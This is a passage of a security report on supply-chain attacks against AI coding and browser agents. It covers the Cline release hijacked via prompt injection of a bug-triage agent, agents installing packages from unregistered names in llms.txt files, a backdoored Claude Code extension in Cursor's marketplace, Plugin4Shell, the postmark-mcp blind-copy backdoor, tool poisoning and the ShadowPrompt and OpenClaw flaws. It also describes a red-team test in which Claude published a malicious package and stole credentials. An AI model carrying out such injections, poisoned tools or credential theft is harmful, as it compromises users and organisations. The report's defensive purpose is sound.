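Companies also publish wrong names themselves. Many websites now have a file called llms.txt, which Common Crawl, a web archive, describes as a small, curated map of a site for language models. If the site documents software, the file may include package names or links to installation instructions. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a study made public in August 2026. Researchers examined 8,265 of these files and their longer versions from 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and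 large technology firms. On 120 domains, about 2%, a file pointed to at least one package or web domain that nobody had registered. Possible reasons include copying errors, renamed or abandoned packages, and AI-written documentation.

The researchers registered some of the names and published packages that would contact them when installed. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted them in less than an hour, and a few dozen more machines followed. The researchers said that Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes had installed the packages. This is strong evidence that agents inside large companies will run code from a name that a stranger has just registered, but weaker evidence of how common the behaviour is, because we don't know how many agents read the files and declined to install the packages.

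Download counts can also be misleading, because security scanners download new packages too. Sophos describes a test in which Claude played the attacker. Claude found a document with instructions for developers to install a PyPI package that did not exist, so it registered the name on the real PyPI and uploaded a malicious package intended for the test environment. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded it. One was a security company's scanner that routinely installs packages to analyse them. Claude's code stole credentials from the scanner and used them to move further into the company's network.

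Signing the documentation would not have prevented the August installations. A signature would reveal tampering by an outsider, but the sites' owners had themselves published the package names that caused the problem. webhosting.today (2026) found that none of 110 hosting-industry sites with an llms.txt file had signed it or provided a checksum, a short code that reveals changes, and that the format has no provision for either.

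### The Cline release that installed a second agent

In the Cline case of February 2026, the compromised package was the genuine one that users meant to install. Cline is an open-source coding agent with a command-line version on npm. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, an outsider used one of Cline's publishing tokens to release version 2.3.0. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version. The outsider had changed only the version number and added an install script, which put a second agent, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. The Hacker News (2026) describes OpenClaw as a popular self-hosted autonomous agent. The advisory on OSV, a public database of software flaws, confirms the change and the times. Cline published a clean version after about eight hours and revoked the token.

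Cline says its own use of an agent exposed its publishing credentials. In December 2025 it set up Claude to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub and gave it shell access. Anyone could attempt a prompt injection by filing a report. The sorting job shared stored files with the job that published releases, which gave an attacker a route to the credentials. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on January 1, but Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on February 9. Cline then removed the sorting job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but staff deleted the wrong npm token. The npm page they used to check their work did not list the exposed token, so it showed no active tokens. The exposed token still worked eight days later.

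Users received OpenClaw, an autonomous agent they had not asked for, and whoever held the token could have installed something worse by the same method. Cline considers the impact low because OpenClaw is a legitimate project and nobody took user data, which is a fair description of the outcome. Cline has since removed the AI sorting jobs and stopped using long-lived npm tokens. It now tests whether old credentials still work instead of relying on a management page.

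### When the registry's proof of origin fails

Cline has replaced the kind of token it failed to revoke with npm's Trusted Publishing. Under this system, a publisher specifies which GitHub repository may release a package, and npm accepts a new version only if it comes from an approved automated job in that repository. Cline's releases now also carry a signed record of the source code and the job that produced them.

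Bloom Security found a flaw in this check during its SlugFest research. Adebayo explains that npm recognised the trusted repository by its name rather than its permanent ID. Someone else can take a GitHub name after its owner gives it up, so a stranger could have taken the right name and passed the check without stealing any credentials. Bloom identified more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million combined downloads. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on October 2, 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem.

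The flaw is another example of the remembered permissions that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. Bloom says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the vulnerable packages, but that does not mean an attacker had altered the package, so the case is better evidence about the check than about actual harm. An installer that accepted npm's proof would have had no obvious reason to reject a release published through the flaw. Even a sound proof establishes only where a release came from, so a malicious publisher can have a valid one.

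### Which defences would have worked

Companies can choose among four common defences:

- **A lockfile** records the exact version of every package in a project, including dependencies, usually with a checksum for each. It is an automatic form of pinning.
- **A waiting period** makes the installer reject any release younger than a set age, such as three days.
- **Disabling install scripts** lets the installer download a package without running its code.
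- **A curated internal registry** offers only packages and versions that the company has reviewed, and machines cannot install from anywhere else.

The table gives a judgement of how each would have performed. The judgement for the Trusted Publishing flaw assumes that an attacker had used it to release a malicious version.

| Case | Lockfile | Waiting period | Install scripts disabled | Curated registry |
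|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package named in the planted file | No | Probably not | Probably, for this package | Yes |
| Unowned names | No | At first | Yes, for the researchers' packages | Yes |
| Cline release | If the user had fixed the version | Yes | Yes | Yes, with review of each version |
| Trusted Publishing flaw | Until the next update | If someone noticed in time | If the harmful code was in the script | Yes, if the review caught it |

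Lockfiles are the least effective defense here because they protect packages a team has already chosen. When an agent adds a new package, the installer writes it into the lockfile. In the Forever case, the install command was in the agent's own settings, so a project's lockfile might never have been used. Lockfiles still help, particularly against a bad update to a familiar package, but a reviewer should check any new name in one as carefully as new code.

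A one-day waiting period would have covered all eight hours of the Cline release. But waiting works only if someone else finds the problem before the period ends, and the campaign behind function-color went unnoticed for about two years. An attacker who registers an unowned name can also leave a harmless package there until it is old enough to pass. Because waiting delays urgent security fixes too, a team needs a way to let a particular release through early.

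Disabling install scripts would have completely stopped the attack in the Cline release, since the script was the only harmful change. Teams can permit scripts by name for legitimate packages that need them. But a package can also carry malicious code in its main program. A coding agent often runs the project's tests soon after installing something, and the code would run then. Blocking install scripts also does little against commands that download a package and run it in one step, as in the react-codeshift case.

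A curated registry is the strongest of the four, but it takes the most time because someone has to review new packages and versions while developers wait for them. A server that automatically copies whatever is on npm is not curated and would have delivered the bad Cline release.

For a small team, disabling install scripts and waiting a few days before installing new releases take little effort, and either would have been enough against the Cline release. Neither deals reliably with package names that an agent finds or invents. For those, the team can require a person to approve any package new to the project. This restores human review only where it is most useful, and it should produce few enough prompts that people still read them. The scaffold or registry has to enforce the rule, because a planted file can include instructions for the agent to ignore it.

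None of these measures would have stopped the Claude Code test, in which the researchers took over an account without installing a package. Tenable, a security company, says defenders have long concentrated on inspecting packages, while newer attacks put their instructions in the agent's configuration files. This also makes cleanup harder, because deleting function-color would leave the attacker's entry in the Codex settings. The owner has to remove that entry too and replace any login tokens the agent could have exposed.

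## The tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

For about 11 hours on October 29, 2026, people who installed or updated Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor, an AI code editor, could receive a copy with a backdoor, hidden code meant to let an attacker into the machine later. The copy came from Cursor's own extension marketplace and carried Anthropic's name and the number of a genuine release, 2.1.312 or 2.1.313. Anthropic's official channels kept offering clean copies. The attacker did not need a publishing token, whereas the outsider who released the bad version of Cline had one of Cline's own.

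### How an extension reaches the editor

An editor extension is an add-on that runs inside the program where a developer writes code. Hall (2026) explains in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that an extension has the permissions of the editor and of the person running it. The extension can therefore read local files and source code as soon as it loads.

To release a new version, the publisher builds a package and uploads it to a marketplace such as Open VSX, which several editors derived from Microsoft's VS Code share. Cursor, also derived from VS Code, takes extensions from Open VSX for its own marketplace and serves them from a cache of stored copies. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* notes that the editor then updates installed extensions automatically unless the user changes the setting. Anyone who had installed an extension had therefore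 agreed to run whatever the cache later held under that name.

According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, the attacker used a stolen credential to put altered copies of the extension directly in the cache. Open VSX never held the malicious code, so anyone who checked there would have found nothing wrong.

### From a supplier's key to the cache

The attack began at Fireworks, a company that Cursor used for training and running AI models. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing records of coding-agent sessions. The sessions were mostly from 2025 and came from users whose settings allowed Cursor to train on their sessions. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker copied the records.

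The key was read-only, but a few of the session records contained working credentials that nobody had removed. With these, the attacker got into some of the online services that Cursor's staff used and found archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials. Cursor says that less than 0.01% of customers had credentials in the records, but a few working credentials were enough for the attacker. An agent's session record can include any password or key the agent came across, so a company that keeps these records for training has to protect them as carefully as the credentials themselves.

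Cursor's monitoring detected the intrusion, and staff began revoking credentials. Cursor's account describes this before the publication of the malicious extension but gives no date for it. If the events happened in that order, the attacker used a credential that staff had not yet revoked. Cursor says it replaced the riskiest credentials first, and one that could change software on customers' machines should have been among them.

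### What the altered copy tried to do

The tampered extension differed from the normal one in only one file, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026). The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded that file, even if the user never opened Claude Code. Claude Code's permission rules could not stop it because they govern what the agent asks to do, and this code ran in the editor, outside the agent.

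The code first tried to set up remote access. It added the attacker's key to those the computer accepts, tried to switch on the remote login service, and then tried to connect to the attacker's server. A background program kept retrying the connection. The code also collected the computer's name, the user's name, the operating system, the public internet address and the email address in the user's Git settings. It collected the names of environment variables too, but not their values, where developers often keep passwords and keys. It sent all this to the attacker, along with the status of the backdoor.

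The attempt at remote access probably failed on most machines because switching on remote login requires administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked. Hall also found a bug in the code for Macs. Without those rights, the code could not detect whether remote login was off, and it continued as if the service were already running.

Cursor's *Security notice* therefore told users that the attacker could not have logged in to most Windows and macOS machines. However, Hall points out that the attacker's key would work on a Mac if its owner had already turned on remote login. Developers have more reason than most people to use remote login, so this exception may apply to a larger share of the affected Macs than of Macs in general.

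### How people found it and what users heard

Hall works for Phorion, a Mac security company that reports detecting the backdoor. Cursor published its notice on October 29 and says it removed the malicious version as soon as it was detected. It then shut down the whole extension marketplace, checked the other extensions, rebuilt the marketplace and worked with a hosting company to take the attacker's server offline. At most 5,000 users requested the affected copies, and the remote connection probably worked on far fewer machines.

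Cursor asked affected users to look for the attacker's key, isolate any machine that had it, and remove both the key and the background program. They also had to use a different computer to replace any credentials the machine could reach. Uninstalling the extension might not be enough, because the background program could keep running without it. For the same reason, updating to Anthropic's next version, 2.1.314, did not clean an affected machine.

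The first notice listed only version 2.1.313. A day later, Cursor added 2.1.312 and specified the Windows and macOS builds, according to the updated Japanese edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*. Someone with 2.1.312 could reasonably have concluded from the first notice that they were safe.

The update also corrected the list of content hashes, which are checksums of files' contents that administrators can use to search for known malicious files. The Windows hash that Cursor first gave for 2.1.313 is listed under 2.1.312 in the update, and the macOS hash for 2.1.313 differs from the one first given. A match is strong evidence that a machine is infected. But an administrator who searched only for the hashes on the first list could have missed an infected machine, so the lack of a match is weak evidence of safety.

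Outside analysts also had trouble working out where the file came from. OpenSourceMalware first reported that the attacker had published the extension on Open VSX and raised the possibility that someone had compromised an Anthropic employee. Phorion also named Open VSX at first, then corrected itself. Its chief technology officer told Ars Technica that the malicious version came from Anthropic's official account on Cursor's marketplace.

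In a post on X, an Anthropic staff member denied that anyone had compromised the company's systems or its employees' laptops, and said that only Cursor users were affected. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* summarises the post, citing The Register. Cursor's explanation two weeks later supported that account. The analysts' mistake was understandable, since the marketplace displayed Anthropic's name beside a file that Anthropic had not made. Users considering the extension would have seen the same name.

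By November 13, Cursor had replaced all credentials in use across its internal systems, cut off Fireworks and started scanning its code and other data for stray credentials. Where its suppliers allow it, a stolen credential should no longer work from an unexpected location. These measures make it harder for an attacker to reach the cache. Cursor's list of measures does not include having the editor check that each download matches what the publisher released. That check would protect users even if someone reached the cache again.

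### Plugin4Shell and the pin that agents did not check

Pinning is meant to prevent silent changes of this kind, but how well it works depends on what the reviewer records about the approved version. On October 29, version 2.1.313 was a different file depending on where the user got it, so pinning the extension to that version number would not have protected someone who installed it from Cursor that morning.

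Marketplaces for coding-agent plugins, which give an agent new tools or instructions, use a stricter identifier. A plugin marketplace is often just a catalogue of where to download each plugin, usually from a Git repository. Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, gives every saved snapshot (a "commit") a 40-character hash computed from its contents and history. The catalogue can list the hash of the commit that someone reviewed. If the plugin's owner later changes the code, the new commit has a different hash, and the agent should keep installing the reviewed commit.

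On September 17, 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that four major coding agents did not enforce this. AIR, which sells security products for agent add-ons, tested Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent asked Git for the pinned commit but did not check that it had received that commit. Because Git can interpret a name in more than one way, someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code. The agent would then install that code and report that it had installed the pinned version.

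The attacker did not need to change anything in the marketplace itself. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways to gain the necessary control: a plugin's author could turn malicious, someone could steal a maintainer's account, or the repository could change hands. The last is a practical risk, since AIR had earlier reported takeovers of the repositories behind 925 agent skills.

AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because an attack needs no action from the victim once a plugin is installed. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an update could make a harmless plugin malicious. The new code would have the same access as the developer using the agent.

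AIR's headline figure of millions of affected agents is an estimate of how many were running vulnerable software, not of how many machines attackers compromised. AIR showed that the flaw was real by building working demonstrations in May, but an attacker would still have needed control of a plugin that people used. The company also has a commercial reason to stress the danger, and it notes in the same report that its own marketplace customers were safe.

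### Four vendors and one missing comparison

The fix is for the agent to check which commit it has after downloading the code, and to stop if this differs from the pinned commit. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a one-line change.

The agent has to make this comparison itself, because the substitution happens after it has read the catalogue. AIR says a marketplace can reduce the risk by accepting plugins only from hosting sites that block the misleading names, which in practice means GitHub. But that would exclude other sites that the agents officially support, and it would not protect Gemini CLI, which had a slightly different version of the flaw.

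AIR told all four vendors in June. Anthropic confirmed on June 17 that it had fixed the problem in Claude Code 2.1.179, and by August 12 AIR had verified OpenAI's fix in Codex 0.146.0. Google said in August that it would not fix Gemini CLI, which it was retiring and had already replaced for most users. Digital Matters checked Copilot, which belongs to Microsoft's GitHub, on September 27 and found no sign of a fix. GitHub's documentation described a pinned plugin as immune to later changes in its repository, but AIR had shown that this protection was incomplete.

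Digital Matters also found that OpenAI's release notes mention the new check, but none of the nine notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 does. Anthropic had good reason not to mention it in June, because the other three products were still vulnerable and a public note could have tipped off attackers. Its silence was harder to justify after AIR published. As of September 18, none of the four vendors had issued an advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the standard public identifier that companies use to track what they need to patch. A company that updates only when it sees a security notice could have kept the vulnerable version for months.

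### What signatures and hashes prove

Both cases involve software from a familiar name, but a different party was untrustworthy in each. With the Claude Code extension, an attacker controlled part of the distributor's storage, and Anthropic, the publisher, had done nothing wrong. With Plugin4Shell, the danger came from whoever controlled the publisher's repository, and the distributor could be honest. Trusting a publisher, a distributor and an exact piece of code are separate decisions, and each needs its own check.

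If a downloaded file has the same content hash as the file a reviewer examined, the two are identical for practical purposes, even if the publisher and distributor are both dishonest. But the hash doesn't show who wrote the code or whether it is safe. If the reviewer missed a backdoor, code pinned to that hash will still contain it.

The expected hash also has to come from a source the attacker cannot change. If Cursor's cache had stored a hash beside each extension, someone able to replace the extension might have replaced the hash too. Plugin4Shell showed that even a correct hash gives no protection unless the installer compares it with the code it receives.

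A publisher uses a secret key to add a **digital signature** to a file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly those contents. A distributor who alters the file cannot produce a new valid signature without the secret key. However, a dishonest publisher or someone who has stolen the key can sign malware. A signature also does not prove that the file is the latest version, because the signature on an old, flawed release usually remains valid.

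Cursor's editor would have rejected the altered extension if it had required Anthropic's signature and had obtained Anthropic's public key independently of the marketplace. If the marketplace had instead automatically signed everything in its cache, the attacker's copy would have received a valid signature too, because that signature would have protected the file only on its way to the user.

A publisher's signature would have given much less protection against Plugin4Shell, since an attacker who had taken over a plugin's repository might also be able to sign its releases. The useful check in that case was the comparison with the reviewed commit. It makes sense to require both checks for an extension or plugin with wide access, because a signature shows that an update came from the expected publisher and a hash shows that it is the one a reviewer approved.

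### Automatic updates

Turning off automatic updates would have protected Cursor users who already had an older, clean version of the extension. But the Claude Code extension includes the agent program, so not updating it can also leave users with a vulnerable agent. Someone who had stopped updating before June would have missed the Plugin4Shell fix.

A company can avoid choosing between these risks by collecting updates centrally. Its staff would download each new version from the publisher's official channel, record its hash, and allow only matching copies onto developers' machines. On October 29, this check would have caught the altered extension, because Anthropic's official copies were clean. It would not help if the publisher released something malicious, so staff would still need to review each version, as with a curated package registry.

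Individual developers cannot realistically do this for every extension, and the editor's maker is better placed to do it for them. Cursor says that after the attack it confirmed that every other extension in its marketplace was authentic. If it did so by comparing each one with the original on Open VSX, it could run the same comparison before serving a file.

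## The postmark-mcp email server

In September 2025, a year before the tampered Claude Code extension, a developer used a connector called postmark-mcp to get other people's email without breaking into their systems. The developer had published it on npm, copying the name and code of a legitimate connector. It let AI agents send email, and from version 1.0.16 it also sent the developer hidden copies of outgoing messages. Koi Security, which found the change, called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

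### Ten days on npm

Postmark is an email delivery service that companies use to send messages such as password resets and newsletters. It had put its own MCP server on GitHub but never published it on npm, so the name postmark-mcp was still available there. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) notes that anyone with an npm account can publish a package.

According to The Hacker News (2025), a developer using the name phanpak uploaded the copy on September 15 and released version 1.0.16 on September 17. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the last version, 1.0.18, to the same day. The only notable difference Snyk found between 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 was a fixed address in the blind-copy field, which adds a recipient the others cannot see.

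The package had been on npm for about two days when its developer added the backdoor. Koi nevertheless describes it as a tool that developers had come to trust over 15 clean versions, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. The developer did not answer Koi's questions, so nobody else knows whether the developer had planned the backdoor from the start. But the developer copied a company's code and name and added the backdoor two days later, so they were probably preparing an attack. Anyone who installed the package for the first time after September 17 received a malicious version.

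The package looked more trustworthy than its age justified. The publisher's npm account had 31 other packages, and the linked GitHub profile seemed to belong to a real software engineer in Paris. The package's author field, where a publisher can write any name, listed a Postmark employee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* identifies that person as the creator of the genuine project, so whoever copied it had probably left the field unchanged.

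Koi's automated scanner flagged the new behaviour in version 1.0.16, and Koi's researchers then read the code. Koi published its findings on September 25, eight days after the malicious release. The wait of three to four days that Tenable's *Download pumping* recommends for new packages would therefore probably have been too short. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact. OSV publicly listed the package as malicious on September 26, in *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

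Deleting the package did not remove existing installations, which could keep sending blind copies of emails until users uninstalled them. Koi and Snyk told users to uninstall the package, search their email logs for the developer's domain, and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

### How many emails the developer received

The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations. Guessing that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, it estimated that the developer was receiving 3,000 to 15,000 emails daily. Koi acknowledged that it was guessing, but several of its assumptions look too high.

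The package was on npm for only about ten days, so 1,500 was close to its total downloads, not a steady weekly rate. Many of those downloads probably involved no user, since npm's *numeric precision matters* confirms that the counts include downloads by build servers, registry mirrors and scanners. In a 2026 test, Tenable published new versions of a package, changing only the version number, and each drew about 135 automated downloads. At that rate, about 12 releases would account for all 1,643 downloads, and Koi counted at least 16. Automated traffic may have been lighter in 2025, but it could still explain most of the total.

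The genuine project wasn't popular either. ReversingLabs reports that it had two stars on GitHub, and one of the company's directors suggested the attack might have been a test.

The server had one tool for sending ordinary emails and another for sending emails based on a saved template. In the code that Snyk published for version 1.0.18, only the first tool added the hidden address, although most accounts of the case refer to "every email". Semgrep describes templates as Postmark's default way of working, so some users may have leaked few messages or none.

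The real figure could therefore be far below 3,000 a day. Neither Koi nor Snyk names a victim. Still, even one affected company could have exposed valuable information, because Postmark's customers use it to send password resets and invoices, and the copies included attachments. Infosecurity Magazine made the estimate look firmer than it was by reporting the 1,500 downloads as 15,000 users.

### Why neither the agent nor the user saw a problem

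When a user asks an agent to send an email, the model fills in the fields that the mail tool offers. In postmark-mcp, these included the recipient, subject, text and optional attachments, but not a blind copy. The server's code added the hidden address after receiving the model's request, so the model never received the address, and its request looked the same before and after the change.

The server then sent the message through Postmark with the user's access token. It returned a line to the agent that accurately reported the successful send and the message's ID, recipient and subject.

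A user who read every approval prompt would have seen an ordinary email to the right person, and that person would have received it with no sign of the extra recipient. A more cautious model would not have helped, because the model was never told to copy the email to another address. Koi's suggestion that AI assistants do whatever a tool tells them, including copying everything to a strange address, therefore does not apply here.

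Network controls had little to detect, because the user's machine only had to contact Postmark, whose servers then delivered the copy. Snyk advised companies to block outgoing traffic to the developer's domain, but that would not have stopped Postmark's servers from sending the copy. A monitor that read only the agent's requests and the tool's replies would also have missed the theft. It would have needed the email logs, which recorded where each message went.

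### What the protocol adds to an old trick

A backdoored email library could do the same to any program that used it, and Semgrep calls the case a familiar supply-chain attack with "a MCP twist". Part of the twist is that an agent may send email many times a day without anyone watching. MCP also gives the server's author a direct way to influence the model.

The model chooses and calls tools based on descriptions that the server adds to its prompt. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *MCPGuard* that the protocol has no way to verify these descriptions. The postmark-mcp description was accurate but left out the blind copy.

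**Tool poisoning** is a form of prompt injection in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. Wang and colleagues consider it the most widely studied threat to MCP. The model tends to treat a description as trusted guidance, so it may follow the instructions without the user noticing. The descriptions of all connected tools share one prompt, so a poisoned description can also change how the model uses tools from other, benign servers. The instructions can take effect even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool.

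Chu classifies postmark-mcp as tool poisoning, but Snyk's analysis of the code contradicts this. The malicious code was in the program itself, and the description contained no hidden instructions. A scanner that looks for suspicious descriptions would not have flagged version 1.0.16.

**Later substitution**, which security researchers often call a "rug pull", means that a tool becomes malicious after people have approved it. Wang and colleagues point out that MCP implementations have no mandatory system for signing versions, recording changes or checking where an update came from. Postmark-mcp was a case of later substitution for anyone who installed an early version and then updated it, although the malicious version came very soon after the first.

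If the server runs on the user's computer, as postmark-mcp did, the user can pin a reviewed version. Someone who had stayed on version 1.0.15 would have been safe. The operator of a remote server can replace its code at any time, and the user has no file to pin. The client could save the approved tool descriptions and ask the user to approve any changes, which would help against a description that is later poisoned. This check wouldn't reveal a change like the one in postmark-mcp, where the description stayed the same.

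### How common malicious servers are

There are many MCP servers to check. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected 67,057 from five registries in June and July 2025. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) drew on 17 marketplaces, and Baidu's alone had 45,340 entries. These figures count listings, and the same project can appear in several marketplaces. They also don't show how many of the servers anyone uses.

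Chu's survey reports that Liu and colleagues found 47 malicious MCP servers on public registries, which stole credentials, ran remote code or altered results. But the study Chu cites, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), is about agent skills, not MCP servers. It confirmed that 157 of the 98,380 skills it examined, or about 0.16%, were malicious. That is useful evidence about skills, but it does not support the count of 47 servers, which is not reliable until its source is clear.

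By coincidence, the same number appears in *Exposed by Design* (2026), which reports tool-poisoning findings on 47 of 414 servers. This cannot be Chu's source, because the audit took place in July 2026 and Chu's literature search ended in April. The share, 11%, is high, but a problem flagged by an audit is weaker evidence than a confirmed attack. The 414 were also only the servers that the researchers could find and fully test. In May, a search engine for internet-connected machines estimated that more than 21,000 MCP-related addresses were online, so the share among all of them could be quite different.

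Other large scans looked for weaknesses in honest servers. For *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an automated analysis of 10,121 servers, which produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. They checked 150 of these by hand and confirmed 124, which suggests that most of the reports describe real flaws. About a third of the reports involved tools on the same server that were dangerous only in combination. Zha and colleagues assumed that the servers were not malicious, so their study did not cover cases like postmark-mcp.

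*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found that 27.2% of servers offered at least one tool that an attacker could exploit as part of a chain. Many such tools are ordinary and useful. For example, email and communication servers ranked highest for tools that could disclose private data, because they are designed to send information. The figure therefore describes what an attacker could do with these servers after gaining influence over an agent, and gives little indication of how many have a dishonest author.

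So the scans are good evidence that flaws are common, but they don't reliably measure what share of servers are deliberately malicious. A scan of public code can also miss a backdoor added in a later version, as the one in postmark-mcp was.

### Lookalikes in 2026

Attackers have continued to imitate trusted names. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), published on June 9, records a malicious npm package called mcp-server-postgres, which imitated the official MCP server for Postgres, a widely used database. The official package has a scoped name, which starts with its publisher's prefix, and the imitation used a similar name without the prefix. The malicious code ran during installation, without needing an agent to call it, and sent out information including the computer's name. Disabling install scripts would have stopped that code.

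*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns that registries accept servers without checking who is registering them, and that attackers choose names that differ from a trusted server's by as little as a hyphen. It recommends tying each server's identity to a cryptographic key and warning users about newly registered servers. It describes these weaknesses but does not measure how often attackers exploit them. Practice varies between registries, and the one that Errico and colleagues examined did require proof of control over a repository or domain.

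A user could have avoided the copy by getting the server from Postmark's GitHub page. Postmark now tells customers not to use any package that claims to come from it but is missing from its official documentation. This advice is sound when the documentation is well maintained, but some companies' documentation has pointed to packages that did not exist.

### What the rules leave to the client

MCP includes an authorisation system based on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. Zha and colleagues write that this system is optional and that many deployments implement only part of it. This is a serious gap for a remote server with private data, because strangers may be able to use its tools. But authorisation would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because its users had deliberately given it a token to send email.

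Whether users are asked for consent also depends mostly on the client. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) reports that Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, asked for permission before each tool call, but that MCP's documentation only recommended such prompts and the protocol did not enforce them. The same server's calls can therefore all need approval in one application and none in another. The client also controls how much of a request the user sees, how long an approval lasts, and whether a changed description requires asking again.

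Even a strict client controls only the request it sends to the server. The client could have shown the user the recipient and text of each email, but postmark-mcp added the blind copy after receiving the request. To block the copy, a limit on recipients would have had to apply after that step, for example at the mail provider.

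## Browser extensions and remote-control gateways

The postmark-mcp server could use only the email accounts that its users had given it tokens for. An agent that clicks and types in its user's browser can use every account the user is logged in to there, which may include email, a bank and an employer's internal systems. It doesn't need tokens because a website stores a cookie in the browser when someone logs in, then treats later requests with that cookie as coming from the same person.

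Browsers normally keep websites apart, so a malicious page in one tab cannot read the email open in the next. An agent crosses this boundary as part of its work, for example when it finds a hotel booking in the user's email and enters the dates on an airline's site. Anthropic warned in 2025 that any web page, embedded document or advertisement may contain malicious instructions, and that a browser agent can act on them in many ways, such as filling in forms or downloading files.

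A remote-control gateway is a program that runs alongside an agent, often on the owner's computer, and passes it instructions the owner sends from a phone or web page. An attacker who takes over the gateway can use whatever the agent can use on that machine, including files, programs and websites. In early 2026, researchers disclosed serious flaws in a browser extension and a gateway, each of which had trusted a web address without good reason.

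### The addresses that Anthropic's extension trusted

Anthropic's Chrome extension puts Claude in a sidebar, from which it can open, read and act on web pages. According to Koi Security's *ShadowPrompt*, the extension had more than 3 million users. Koi discovered that any website could send instructions to the extension, and Claude would treat them as the user's own. The user only had to visit the page and would see no permission prompt.

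The extension could accept prompts from web pages because Anthropic had built a demonstration for new users that worked this way. It checked the sender's address against an allowlist, but the list covered every subdomain of claude.ai (any address ending in .claude.ai), and some of those subdomains ran code that Anthropic had not written. One hosted a CAPTCHA made by Arkose Labs. An old version of the CAPTCHA was still online and had a cross-site scripting flaw, which let other websites run their own code under the subdomain's address. The extension accepted prompts from that code as if they came from Anthropic.

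The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, concludes that an extension's trust boundary includes every address the extension trusts, along with any third-party components there. On that view, Anthropic's list made the extension depend on how well Arkose cleaned up its old files. Whoever wrote the list probably meant it to cover only Anthropic's own pages, but the extension could check only the domain name.

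Koi demonstrated the attack on a Google account and gained lasting access to the owner's email, files and contacts. It reports no real attacks. It also does not say how often Claude carried out the planted requests, so the demonstration proves the danger was real but not that all 3 million users would have lost their accounts.

Koi told Anthropic about the flaw on December 26, 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On January 15, 2026, Anthropic released a fix that accepts prompts only from the exact address https://claude.ai. Koi checked the fix three days later and advises users to run version 1.0.41 or higher. The public learned of the flaw in March, when The Hacker News (2026) covered Koi's findings.

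Koi praises Anthropic's response, and 20 days is a reasonable time to fix the extension, but the CAPTCHA fix took longer. Anthropic closed the report on January 27, then reopened it two days later because people with older versions of the extension were still at risk until Arkose repaired its CAPTCHA component. Koi reported the flaw to Arkose on February 3, 39 days after first telling Anthropic, and Arkose fixed it on February 19. Either fix would have stopped the attack, so telling Arkose earlier could have protected everyone sooner, including people who had not updated the extension.

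### OpenClaw's control page

The tampered Cline release installed the agent OpenClaw on users' machines in February 2026, shortly after OpenClaw had a serious flaw of its own. People run OpenClaw on their own computers and can manage it through a web page, the Control UI, which connects to a gateway. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) explains that this page took the gateway's address from the link that opened it without checking it, then automatically connected and sent the owner's saved login token. If the owner clicked a malicious link or visited a malicious site, the token could go to an attacker's server.

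An attacker with the token could connect to the owner's gateway, change its settings, including the sandbox and the rules for which tools the agent could use, and run commands on the machine. One stolen login was therefore enough to direct the agent and remove its limits. The theft would have done less damage if OpenClaw had required a separate login for changes to the sandbox.

According to GitLab's advisory, limiting a gateway to connections from the same computer did not protect its owner, because the victim's own browser runs on that computer and starts the connection. Counts of gateways visible from the internet are therefore a poor measure of how many people this flaw put at risk, since they leave out everyone who followed the usual advice and kept the gateway private.

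The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) reports that OpenClaw released the fix on January 30, in version 2026.1.29. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) records that an attacker needed no existing access but did need some action from the victim, such as a click. On February 3 the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the possible technical impact as total but listed exploitation as proof of concept only, according to GCVE (2026), a public database of flaws. That assessment came two days after the flaw's publication, so it is weak evidence about later attacks. Updating stops the page from leaking the token, but an owner who may have opened a malicious link should also replace the token, since an attacker might already have it.

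In July, OpenClaw disclosed another flaw in the Control UI's trust checks. When an owner connects a new device, the gateway checks whether the request comes from nearby. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53817* (2026) reports that in some setups on a local network, a caller could fake the request's origin and obtain a lasting administrator token. The caller already needed network access or a shared login, so strangers on the internet could not use the flaw directly. But a visitor with brief access to an office network might have kept control of the agent long after leaving.

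### How often agents follow hostile pages

Both flaws were ordinary software bugs, and ordinary fixes repaired them. Prompt injection can make a browser agent fail even when all its software works correctly. Anthropic has published detailed measurements of how often this happens with its models.

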